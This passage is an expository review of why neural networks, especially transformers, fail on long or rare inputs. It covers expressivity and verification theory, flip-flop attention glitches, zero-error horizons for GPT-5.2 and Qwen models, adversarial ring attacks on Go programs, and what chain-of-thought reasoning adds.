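But the result assumes that every symbol is equally likely, which isn't true of real logs. C may also be enormous. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for it. One contains the number of values the number format can represent, raised to the power d + 1, where d is the size of an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and d = 128, that factor is about 10⁶²¹. The other formula doesn't depend on d but grows very quickly with the vocabulary size. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet give realistic numbers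 for particular tasks and models.

### How the hard cases relate to trained models

The theorem about C-RASP concerns exact correctness at every length, so it also covers errors on strings far too long for any real model to receive. If inputs have a fixed maximum length, a tester could in principle check correctness by trying all of them. This is infeasible even for short inputs. For example, if each line of a log can be one of three kinds, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible logs of 100 lines. Testing a sample instead raises a separate, statistical question about how low a failure rate the sample can establish.

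A real network is also unlikely to contain the program for x² − 61y² = 1, because at the smallest solution the program has to distinguish two totals of about 3 × 10¹⁸ that differ by 1. Consecutive 64-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 512 apart, and language models usually work with less precision than that.

The theorem concerns the worst pair of programs of each size, and most pairs may differ on short strings. It does not imply that trained models resemble the hard cases. The experiments on 125 regular languages by Yang, Veseli and colleagues are mildly reassuring. If training had usually produced a program that differs from the correct one on inputs just longer than those used in training, accuracy would have collapsed even on the languages that have C-RASP programs, but it did not.

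Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that accuracy in such experiments always falls eventually. They suggest their result as one reason, because a learner may need impractically long strings to identify the right program. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it happens for the tasks in those experiments. Attention dilution and imprecise weights would also make accuracy fall with length, and seem a more likely explanation for simple tasks.

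Still, a tester can't rule out the hard cases from the model's size. The bounds depend on the size of the program that describes the model's behaviour, but the tester knows only the number of parameters. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes 112 billion bits to write down. Its behaviour on a given task may be equivalent to a five-line program, but without evidence for that, a bound exponential in the model's size is no practical help.

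### Checking the parameters instead of the outputs

A tester could try to avoid long inputs by analysing the network's parameters instead. This approach, called formal verification, aims to prove that no input produces a forbidden output, for instance that the agent never answers "active" when given a log in which the permission has lapsed.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the simplest form of this task, which is to decide whether any input makes a given transformer produce a certain output. No algorithm can always answer this correctly for a kind of transformer that theorists often study, in which attention averages over the best-scoring positions. This remains true even if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

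A maximum input length, such as a finite context window, makes the problem solvable, but solving it may still take too long. The problem is then NP-complete, which means that we can quickly check that a given input is bad, but finding one may take time exponential in the maximum length. The problem is harder still if we measure the effort against the number of digits in the maximum length. Fixed-width arithmetic also makes the problem solvable, even without a limit on length, but the worst cases again take exponential time or more.

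Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found even harder cases among transformers whose attention selects exactly one position. One example is a transformer that checks whether a string counts in binary, as in 0000#0001#0010#…#1111#. At each marker, the network looks back to the previous marker and checks that the number has gone up by one. For n-digit numbers, the shortest valid string contains 2^n numbers, although the network's size grows only polynomially with n.

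Bergsträßer and colleagues arranged such counters in rows and had the network compare each entry with the most recent one that had the same number. The shortest accepted string must then have a length of at least 2^(2^n), which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. Every fixed-precision transformer is equivalent to some finite automaton, so the bound of 2n − 2 for automata applies, where n is instead the number of states, but the automaton can have doubly exponentially many states.

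They also proved that deciding whether such a network accepts any string, or whether two such networks agree on all strings, is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The difficulty comes partly from attention that picks the latest of several equally good matches. If every layer looks only at earlier positions and picks the earliest match, deciding whether the network accepts any string falls into an easier class. But an agent needs to find the latest match to read a permission log with "granted" and "withdrawn" entries, so a network designed without this ability would be easier to verify but worse suited to the task.

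In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether a transformer accepts at least one string, even if the transformer has just two attention layers and no information about positions. Such a transformer can multiply counts. For example, it can square the share of x's in a string. The first layer computes the share, and the second averages that share over the string, counting it as zero wherever the symbol isn't x.

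A network of this kind could test x² − 61y² = 1 directly, without needing the input to spell out the multiplications. The shortest string it accepts would have about 2 billion symbols, far fewer than 6 × 10¹⁸ but still too many for a million-token context. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also trained transformers on simpler nonlinear rules, such as whether the square of one count is at least as large as another count, and found that the transformers learned these rules efficiently. Transformers can therefore learn some rules that involve products of counts, though these inequalities are far easier than an exact equation between huge numbers.

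None of these results rules out verifying a particular model. A method that sometimes returns no answer can still prove many useful properties, and researchers have built such methods for transformers. Software can now verify many ordinary feed-forward networks, and its developers compare their tools in a yearly competition. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, verification tools still largely cannot handle transformers.

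## What do such failures look like in trained systems?

Researchers have found errors in small transformers that must remember one bit, in a commercial language model asked to count and multiply, and in Go programs that normally beat the best professionals. Ordinary tests could miss these errors. The systems have little in common, so researchers need to check separately for each one whether a limit of expressivity explains its errors.

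### Remembering one bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses a task named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Each string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i means that the next bit doesn't matter, and r reads the memory. The model has to supply the bit after each r, which must equal the bit after the latest w. In the string w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0, the last bit is 0 because the only write stored a 0.

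This is the permission log in which any number of unrelated lines can follow the latest "granted" or "withdrawn". The task has no C-RASP program, which suggests that transformers will make errors on longer strings, but Liu and colleagues found errors while keeping every string at 512 symbols (256 instructions) and changing only the mix of instructions.

In the training strings, the first instruction was always a write and the last always a read. Each instruction in between was an ignore with probability 80%, a write with probability 10% and a read with probability 10%. The main model had six layers, eight attention heads per layer and 19 million parameters. On new strings with the same mix, such models can appear to have learned the task perfectly. Liu and colleagues also tested them on sparse strings, with 98% ignores, and on dense strings, with 10%. The transformers made errors on both,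 which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The error rate varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed, and even between successive checkpoints of one run.

A one-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network twenty years older than the transformer, made no errors on the same task in any of 100 runs, even with a twentieth as many training strings.

Language models with around ten billion parameters could also do the task when it was phrased in everyday language and the prompt included examples. They made occasional errors, which became more likely as the sequence grew.

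### Why ordinary test strings miss these errors

A correct read also shows the stored bit, so a model can copy the bit from the most recent write or read. The hard case is therefore a long unbroken run of ignores. The chance that 100 given consecutive instructions are all ignores is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, with the training mix and 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, with the sparse mix.

Only about one training string in 150 million contains a run of 100, even though such a run can start at many places in a string. Liu and colleagues published 16 million training strings and 16,000 test strings with the same mix. The training strings have about a 10% chance of including even one such run, and the test strings have about a 0.01% chance. By contrast, about half of the sparse strings include such a run.

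Dense strings are unusual in a different way. They have about 115 writes, while a training string has about 26 and seldom more than 40, so the model could copy far more outdated bits by mistake. A tester who drew strings from the training mix would almost never see either kind, but could produce both by changing one number in the program that generates the strings.

The glitches are good evidence that ordinary tests can miss a fault, but weaker evidence that the fault is systematic. A long gap makes an error more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since most answers on sparse strings were correct. A network trained from a different random start may also fail on different strings.

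Errors can be frequent on some kinds of string. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) repeated the experiment with the same training mix and added test strings of 1,024 symbols. The standard transformer was almost perfect on two of the three kinds of test string at both lengths, but its accuracy on the third kind averaged about 90% at 512 symbols and 84% at 1,024.

### How attention ends up on the wrong instruction

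A two-layer transformer can represent the task. For example, the first layer can attach each bit to the instruction before it, and the second can look up the latest write. The hard part is getting the attention scores right for every gap.

A hypothetical attention head adds 300 points to the score of every earlier write or read, and subtracts 3 points from any instruction's score for each instruction of distance. The later of two neighbouring writes gets e³ (about 20) times the weight of the earlier one. A write 100 instructions back scores 300 − 300 = 0, while the ignore just before the read scores −3, so the write still gets about 90% of the weight. A write 102 instructions back scores −6, and the recent ignores get about 95% of the weight. Each further instruction of distance divides the write's weight by about 20 again, so later layers soon have almost nothing to amplify.

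Gaps of more than 100 almost never occur in training, so raising the bonus above 300 would barely reduce the training loss. A smaller penalty for distance would let the head reach further back, but older writes would then keep more of the weight, which causes errors in dense strings. A bonus of about 800 would cover every possible gap in a string of 256 instructions, so a solution exists for strings of this length, but a faulty one fits the training data almost as well.

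*TRA* (2025), which proposes a modified form of attention, explains failures on longer inputs in a similar way. Its hypothesis is that in standard attention, information about what a token is conflicts with information about where it is. According to *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), state-space models, which are networks that carry a state forward from symbol to symbol, can easily represent the task at any length, but the known transformer constructions do not automatically extend to longer strings.

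Liu and colleagues considered several possible causes of the errors in trained networks. A model that used only the last few tokens would fail on long gaps, but this can't explain the errors on dense strings or the many correct answers on sparse ones. Attention dilution is a better candidate for long gaps. They also showed that a one-layer network can put nearly all its attention on the wrong position unless its weights satisfy an exact geometric condition. In one network trained to concentrate its attention, they found a head that attended to the first write in the string instead of the latest.

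### What reduced the glitches

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to find out what reduces these errors. Including rare strings in training helped most, by a wide margin. When they trained the 19-million-parameter model on an equal mixture of strings with 10%, 90% and 98% ignores, it made far fewer errors on all three kinds, and in 6 of 25 runs they detected none. Because all three kinds were now in the training data, these tests don't show how the model would handle a proportion of ignores it wasn't trained on.

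Larger networks, longer training and more strings of the original kind also helped, but by orders of magnitude less. They sometimes improved results on sparse strings at the expense of dense ones. *TRA* describes the problem as independent of scale, which is too strong given these improvements. Penalizing spread-out attention during training reduced errors about tenfold. This penalty and randomly dropping parts of the input vectors during training helped most on sparse strings, while fixed position vectors helped most on dense ones. No remedy of this kind reliably removed the errors on both.

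These results show that a transformer can represent the rule and that training can find a good solution when it has suitable examples. The failure is therefore mainly one of generalization from one mix of strings to another, not of expressivity. The architecture still matters, because the LSTM generalized correctly from the original mix, while the transformer did so less reliably.

Liu and colleagues suggest that attention glitches cause some of the errors where language models contradict information in the prompt. They did not test this, and say testing it would be hard in models whose training data they can't control. Their experiments show how such errors could arise but don't measure how often they occur.

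### How far GPT-5.2 gets without a mistake

A tester can also look for failures by starting with the easiest questions and trying every one. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposed the zero-error horizon as a measure of how far a model gets. For a fixed model, task and prompt, let Tₙ be the set of all questions up to size n, and let C be the set that the model answers correctly when it always picks the most probable token. The horizon is

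max { n : every question in Tₙ is also in C }.

A horizon of 10 means that the model answers every question up to size 10 correctly and gets at least one question of size 11 wrong. Sato applied this to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in the version of December 2025:

| Task | Horizon | A question just beyond it | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Numbers up to 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
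| PARITY | 4 symbols | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Balanced parentheses | 10 symbols | A nested string of 11 symbols | Not balanced | Balanced |
| Fewest colours for a graph | 4 points | Links 1–2, 1–4, 1–5, 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

In the last task, linked points need different colours. Two colours are enough here, because points 1 and 3 can share one and points 2, 4 and 5 can share the other. The parentheses question is also easy, because an odd number of parentheses cannot balance.

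Transformers can do all of this. Hahn and Rofin's two-layer networks solved PARITY on strings six times as long. The errors Sato reports occur at lengths where the impossibility results don't rule out correct answers, so they don't confirm those results, although the paper's title may suggest that they do.

The PARITY error also isn't rare like flip-flop errors, since anyone who tried all 32 strings of five symbols would find it. Testers could miss it because they don't think to ask such easy questions of a model that, as Sato notes, can write code for complex fluid simulations. The multiplication error is harder to find by chance. GPT-5.2 answered all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 correctly, so a random sample from that range would have contained no errors.

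### Tokens or lack of practice

One possible cause is tokenization. Many tokenizers merge neighbouring characters, so 11000 might reach a model as the two tokens 110 and 00. The model then doesn't receive the individual symbols, so it must have learned how many 1s each token contains. The same applies to parentheses if the tokenizer merges several into one token. A model that miscounts a run of parentheses by one could mistake an unbalanced string for a balanced one.

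Tokenization probably isn't the whole explanation. A tokenizer that merges up to three digits would also split 1100, but GPT-5.2 was right on all 16 strings of four symbols. The graph-colouring question lists its links as pairs of small numbers, so merging characters hides little of the relevant information. Sato did not test the effect of tokenization, which could be done by putting a space between the symbols and running the whole search again.

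Lack of practice is a plausible alternative. Web pages contain many multiplication tables but few statements about whether a particular string has an even number of 1s. Sato's results for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, give some evidence about practice in multiplication. The first three columns of results come from one prompt, and the last shows how the horizon varied over five:

| Parameters | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | Errors | Horizon | Horizon over five prompts |
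|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 4,412 | 0 | 0–10 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 2,360 | 20 | 10–20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 2,032 | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 668 | 22 | 21–22 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 287 | 26 | 26–43 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 140 | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 141 | 42 | 40–45 |

The two largest models made almost the same number of errors, but their horizons on the first prompt were 33 and 42. The errors tend to involve larger numbers and products that require carrying. If the largest model's 141 errors were instead equally likely to fall on any of the 9,801 products, it would have less than one chance in a hundred billion of getting the first 1,764 right.

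Sato argues that larger models rely less on memorized products and more on rules. Part of the evidence is that their errors look more like slips in long multiplication. The share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 was off by 100. Carries also affected larger models' accuracy more, as we would expect if they were calculating.

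Sato also compared accuracy with how often each product appears in a large collection of web text. The rank correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, but part of that fall is a side effect of the largest model's high accuracy. Because the largest model got only 141 of 9,801 answers wrong, its correlation couldn't exceed about 0.21, while the smallest model's could have been as high as 0.86. As a share of the possible maximum, the correlation fell much less steeply, from about 31% to 18%, so the largest model may still depend partly on memorized examples.

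### What a zero-error horizon guarantees

A horizon is stronger evidence within its range than a high score on a sample, because the tester has tried every question in that range. But it holds only for the prompt used in the test. With Sato's baseline prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model multiplied correctly up to 15. When the prompt told it that it was a calculator, it made an error at 13. The 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the wording. Sato therefore recommends measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result in safety-critical work. Testing several prompts still can't cover a multiplication in the middle of a long document, because the surrounding text differs every time.

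The measure is also sensitive to a single error. A model that would otherwise reach 100 has a horizon of 9 if it gets one question of size 10 wrong. Sato reasonably considers this an advantage in an alarm, but a company can't tell from the horizon alone whether errors beyond it are common or very rare.

Exhaustive testing soon takes too much computation, as it does for permission logs. Sato developed methods that make the search up to ten times faster, but for binary strings this only extends it to strings about three symbols longer.

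OpenAI has released newer models since Sato's tests, and a horizon measured on GPT-5.2 doesn't apply to them. A correct answer from a current model about 11000 would show little, because the example is now public and a developer may have trained on it. A fair comparison would repeat the whole search with several prompts.

### Go programs that lose to a weak opponent

The strongest Go programs show how a fault can remain in a system that outperforms every human at its task, although they are not language models and most do not use transformers. They combine a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations, and most train by playing against themselves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player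 captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, often until one move before the capture.

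The opponent, which loses to amateurs, won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo's search evaluated 4,096 positions per move, enough to play better than any human, the opponent won 97%. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the method to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the fault isn't specific to KataGo.

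According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), such positions rarely occur in games between people, but a player can produce them reliably. KataGo had been public for years, and many professionals had studied with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before. David Wu, who developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

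### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu gave a possible explanation in a discussion of the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each basic step combined information from a point and its immediate neighbours, and information from the far side of the board had to travel through many layers. A natural way to count a group's liberties is therefore to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

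Suppose 20 stones form a line and each has one liberty of its own. Totals travel in from both ends, and after enough layers every stone has the correct count of 20. If the same 20 stones form a ring, the totals never reach an end, so they keep growing. After 30 layers, each stone has received 30 liberties from each direction, which with its own makes 61 instead of 20. A network that used this method would treat the ring as much safer than it is.

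To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already included, which takes a more complex procedure and more of its capacity. The simple count would be a shortcut solution that works in almost every game, since Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn the more complex procedure.

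Two observations support this explanation. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone that closed the ring. The activity differed clearly at layer 26, in a few channels, and retraining on ring positions changed the same channels. These results link the fault to the ring itself, but don't show that those channels count liberties. Wu was more than 70% confident in the explanation as a broad account.

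### What retraining repaired

From December 2022, KataGo's training included positions with rings. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program soon defended well against the original opponent. But when Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained their opponents further against the new versions, they found attacks that worked again:

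| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
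| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI. The last row comes from an experiment in which Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had already trained against. A new attacker still beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, despite being trained with less than 5% as much computing. At 4,096 positions per move, that attacker won only 4% of games, so the retraining made KataGo harder to beat.

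People see the different rings as minor variations on one trick. In a later discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained why a network may not recognize the similarity. The ring can be large or small, the group inside can be alive or dead, and each group involved can have a different number of liberties. A few practice positions can't cover all the combinations, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough.

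This may be why adding rare examples worked better for flip-flops. Flip-flop strings vary mainly in how far apart the instructions are and how many matter, so three mixes of training strings cover much of the range. A company's permission log is closer to the flip-flop task if its format is fixed, and closer to Go if people describe permissions in their own words.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

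Wu's explanation suggests that a different architecture might avoid the fault. In a transformer, attention can relate any two points on the board within one layer, so totals don't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which treats parts of an image (here, the board) as tokens. The program won two of three games against professionals and, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, is just short of superhuman when it searches 32,768 positions per move.

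The transformer had the same fault, so the fault does not require convolution. After further training against the transformer, an attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 positions per move, although it is so weak that it should never beat a player of this strength.

Tseng and colleagues go further and conclude that convolutional architectures are not its cause. The experiment doesn't rule out that convolution makes the fault worse. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. Both played the original attacker from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. The attacker won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against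 the mixed one. The mixed network was also better at predicting who would end up owning each point.

Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, which gives it one advantage in the comparison. The results for retrained versions of KataGo show how much difference a new attacker can make. So the architecture seems to affect how easily the fault arises, but there is no evidence that changing it removes the fault.

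Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. But Ju and colleagues trained these two networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network still lost most of its games from the ring positions. Large vulnerable rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so a scarcity of examples explains the losses better than self-play alone.

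The experiments also don't suggest that the networks are unable to represent the right answers, since retraining corrected KataGo's judgement of many ring positions without changing its architecture. The experiments don't show whether a network of that size could judge every possible ring correctly.

The gift attack involves no ring, which supports the explanation that these failures come from scarce examples. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back. The recapture is illegal under the superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier whole-board position. Wu notes that similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where the gift is harmless because the rule doesn't apply. The network's input includes the moves that the rule forbids, but Wu found that in the positions behind the gift attack, its predictions stayed the same whichever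 version of the rule was in force.

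## Do written reasoning and tools remove the limits?

Extra computation did not fully protect KataGo, which lost most of its games to the ring attack even when it searched ten million positions per move. Language models can use extra computation more flexibly, by writing out intermediate steps or running a program. Most of the limits described so far apply to a single forward pass, so a model that works in steps might avoid them.

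### Why writing adds computing power

Each written token becomes input to the next pass, so later passes can build on earlier results. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of dependent operations about 50,000 layers long. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this length the model's effective depth.

The task of tracking five objects shows what this buys. Suppose the log lists four swaps, and the model writes down the whole row after each one:

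| Step | Places swapped | Row the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | D C A E B |

For each new line, the model has to read the latest row, find the next swap in the log and apply it. There are 120 possible rows and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. The table and the number of layers stay the same however long the log is, whereas the table for a single round of lookups becomes enormous as the log gets longer.

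Feng and colleagues proved a similar contrast for school mathematics, using whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can, in one pass, evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length or solve systems of linear equations of every size. But a transformer with vectors of constant size can do both by writing out the working. Five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations. Only the parameter values have to grow with the problem.

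### What a given number of steps can do

How much power a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out the main cases for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Order log n | Only problems that a program can solve with memory of order log n |
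| Order n | Every regular language, including tracking any fixed number of objects |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because a program with very little memory can store the few written tokens and recompute each pass from the input. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few steps would help. A quadratic number of steps is enough to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network with one-way links. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* explains that with no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

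The positive results assume idealized attention, which averages equally over the highest-scoring positions, and slightly altered layer normalization. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

### Tasks that need long reasoning

Companies pay for every written token, so they would like to shorten the reasoning, but some tasks require a minimum length. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers in which each attention head picks exactly one position need a number of written steps proportional to the input's length to solve PARITY.

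The proof fixes some of the input symbols so that they attract the attention of every head. Each written token can then depend on only a bounded number of the symbols that are still free. If the chain of thought is short, fixing those symbols too determines everything the model writes, including its answer. Most of the input can still change, and changing any one free bit reverses the correct answer to PARITY, so the model must be wrong on some strings. The same method shows that multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path exists in a network need at least a linear number of steps. For regular languages, these transformers need either no written steps or a linear number.

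Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on PARITY with strings of up to 500 symbols. Models that wrote the running answer after every symbol or every third symbol succeeded, but those that wrote it much less often failed. Meaningless dots in place of these steps helped far less, even when there were more dots than input symbols, so the content of the steps matters as well as the extra passes.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, used a different idealized model, which limits how much information can pass from one part of a text to the next. They proved that, in this model, MAJORITY and finding paths in a network need a number of written tokens that grows linearly with the input's length. PARITY needs none, because a single bit can summarize everything before any point in the string. Small trained transformers show the opposite pattern, learning MAJORITY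 in a single pass but struggling with PARITY. A lower bound of this kind therefore applies to an idealized machine, and it takes experiments to show whether real models behave the same way.

On these tasks, Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote even more. Tight limits on reasoning length made performance much worse. An agent that checks a permission against a 50,000-line log might therefore need to write tens of thousands of steps for each check. A company that caps reasoning to save money could bring back the errors that reasoning had removed.

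### Learning to write the steps

Written steps also make some tasks easier to learn. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer transformer learning to compute the parity of k chosen bits. Any finite-precision gradient-based method needs many updates if the model isn't trained on intermediate results, but one update is enough if the training data supply the correct intermediate parities at each step. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning guarantee for PARITY over all input bits when the model writes steps, and a much weaker one when it does not. These results fit Hahn and Rofin's finding that solutions with written steps are far less fragile.

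Feng and colleagues confirmed the benefit of written reasoning in experiments on arithmetic, linear equations and two standard programming problems. Three-layer transformers trained on worked solutions were nearly perfect on all four tasks, although a solution for five equations ran to about 500 tokens. Models trained to give the answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. The step-by-step models' accuracy on arithmetic remained above 95% even when 30% of the training examples lacked a step and contained a wrong token.

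A model trained on expressions with 1 to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. Those are only slightly longer than its training examples, so the result doesn't show how well it would do when the reasoning has to be several times longer than any it was trained on.

### Why longer reasoning may not generalize

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of length generalization to the written reasoning steps. A model writes these steps by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far. The theory suggests that its prediction rule should have a program in C-RASP, the counting language, if the rule is to work on longer texts.

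They proved that if such a program chooses every token from a fixed, finite vocabulary, it can decide only problems in TC0, however many tokens it writes. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no such program can track five objects. Without one, Huang and colleagues' idealized learner keeps failing at the task as training lengths grow, provided test lengths grow fast enough. Writing out steps lets a transformer represent solutions to problems outside TC0, but training on short examples may not produce a solution that works on long ones.

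Kraus and colleagues trace the difficulty to two operations. One is copying or looking up an item by its position in a long list. In the table of swaps above, the model has to find swap 401 after writing row 400, even though the log may contain hundreds of identical swaps. The other is finding the most recent value of something, which makes the "granted" and "withdrawn" log hard once unrelated lines can follow. Simulating a Turing machine requires both, because the model must locate a cell of the machine's memory and find the last value written there.

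The proposed remedy changes the format of the text. For the lookup problem, each item in the input gets a unique label, called a signpost token. The model writes the label next to each step and searches for a matching label instead of a position. To avoid searching for the latest value, the model logs only changes, such as "inactive to active". If a permission starts out inactive, it is active now exactly when the log contains more changes to active than changes to inactive. A program can compare those two counts without knowing which change came last.

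Kraus and colleagues proved that transformers with both devices and an unlimited supply of labels can simulate any Turing machine in a way that the idealized learner extends to longer problems. The number of written tokens grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

PARITY is in TC0, so it needs no labels, but the format of the written reasoning still matters. For the string 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd". It keeps alternating until it has written one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. This only requires it to compare the number of words with the number of 1s. The usual method is to write a running answer for each symbol, which requires the model to keep finding its place in the string.

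Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of length up to 30 or 50, then tested them on problems up to twice as long. On PARITY, the new format worked at twice the training length, where the usual format failed. With labels, models tracked five objects up to about 1.7 times the training length, and they did better still when they also recorded changes. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers reported the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer problems.

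Labels also generally helped three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which were prompted without further training. In another test, the models had to state a variable's final value after many lines of code. They did much better when a comment on each line gave the old and new values. But whoever writes these comments must already know the old value, so they have done part of the tracking before the model starts.

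A real model has a finite context, so it needs only finitely many labels. The theorem does not show at what length an ordinary chain of thought will fail, but it gives a reason to test reasoning on problems longer than those in training, even when the model reasons perfectly on short ones.

### The debate about reasoning collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple reported such failures in commercial models. They tested models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and taking people across a river in a small boat.

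Shojaee and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also started to write less, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Including the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

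A sudden collapse does not require a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of chances to go wrong:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
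|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% |

A steady error rate of 1% would therefore look like a collapse at around eight disks, where the models began to fail. It would not explain why they wrote less, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake within the first 50 with twelve.

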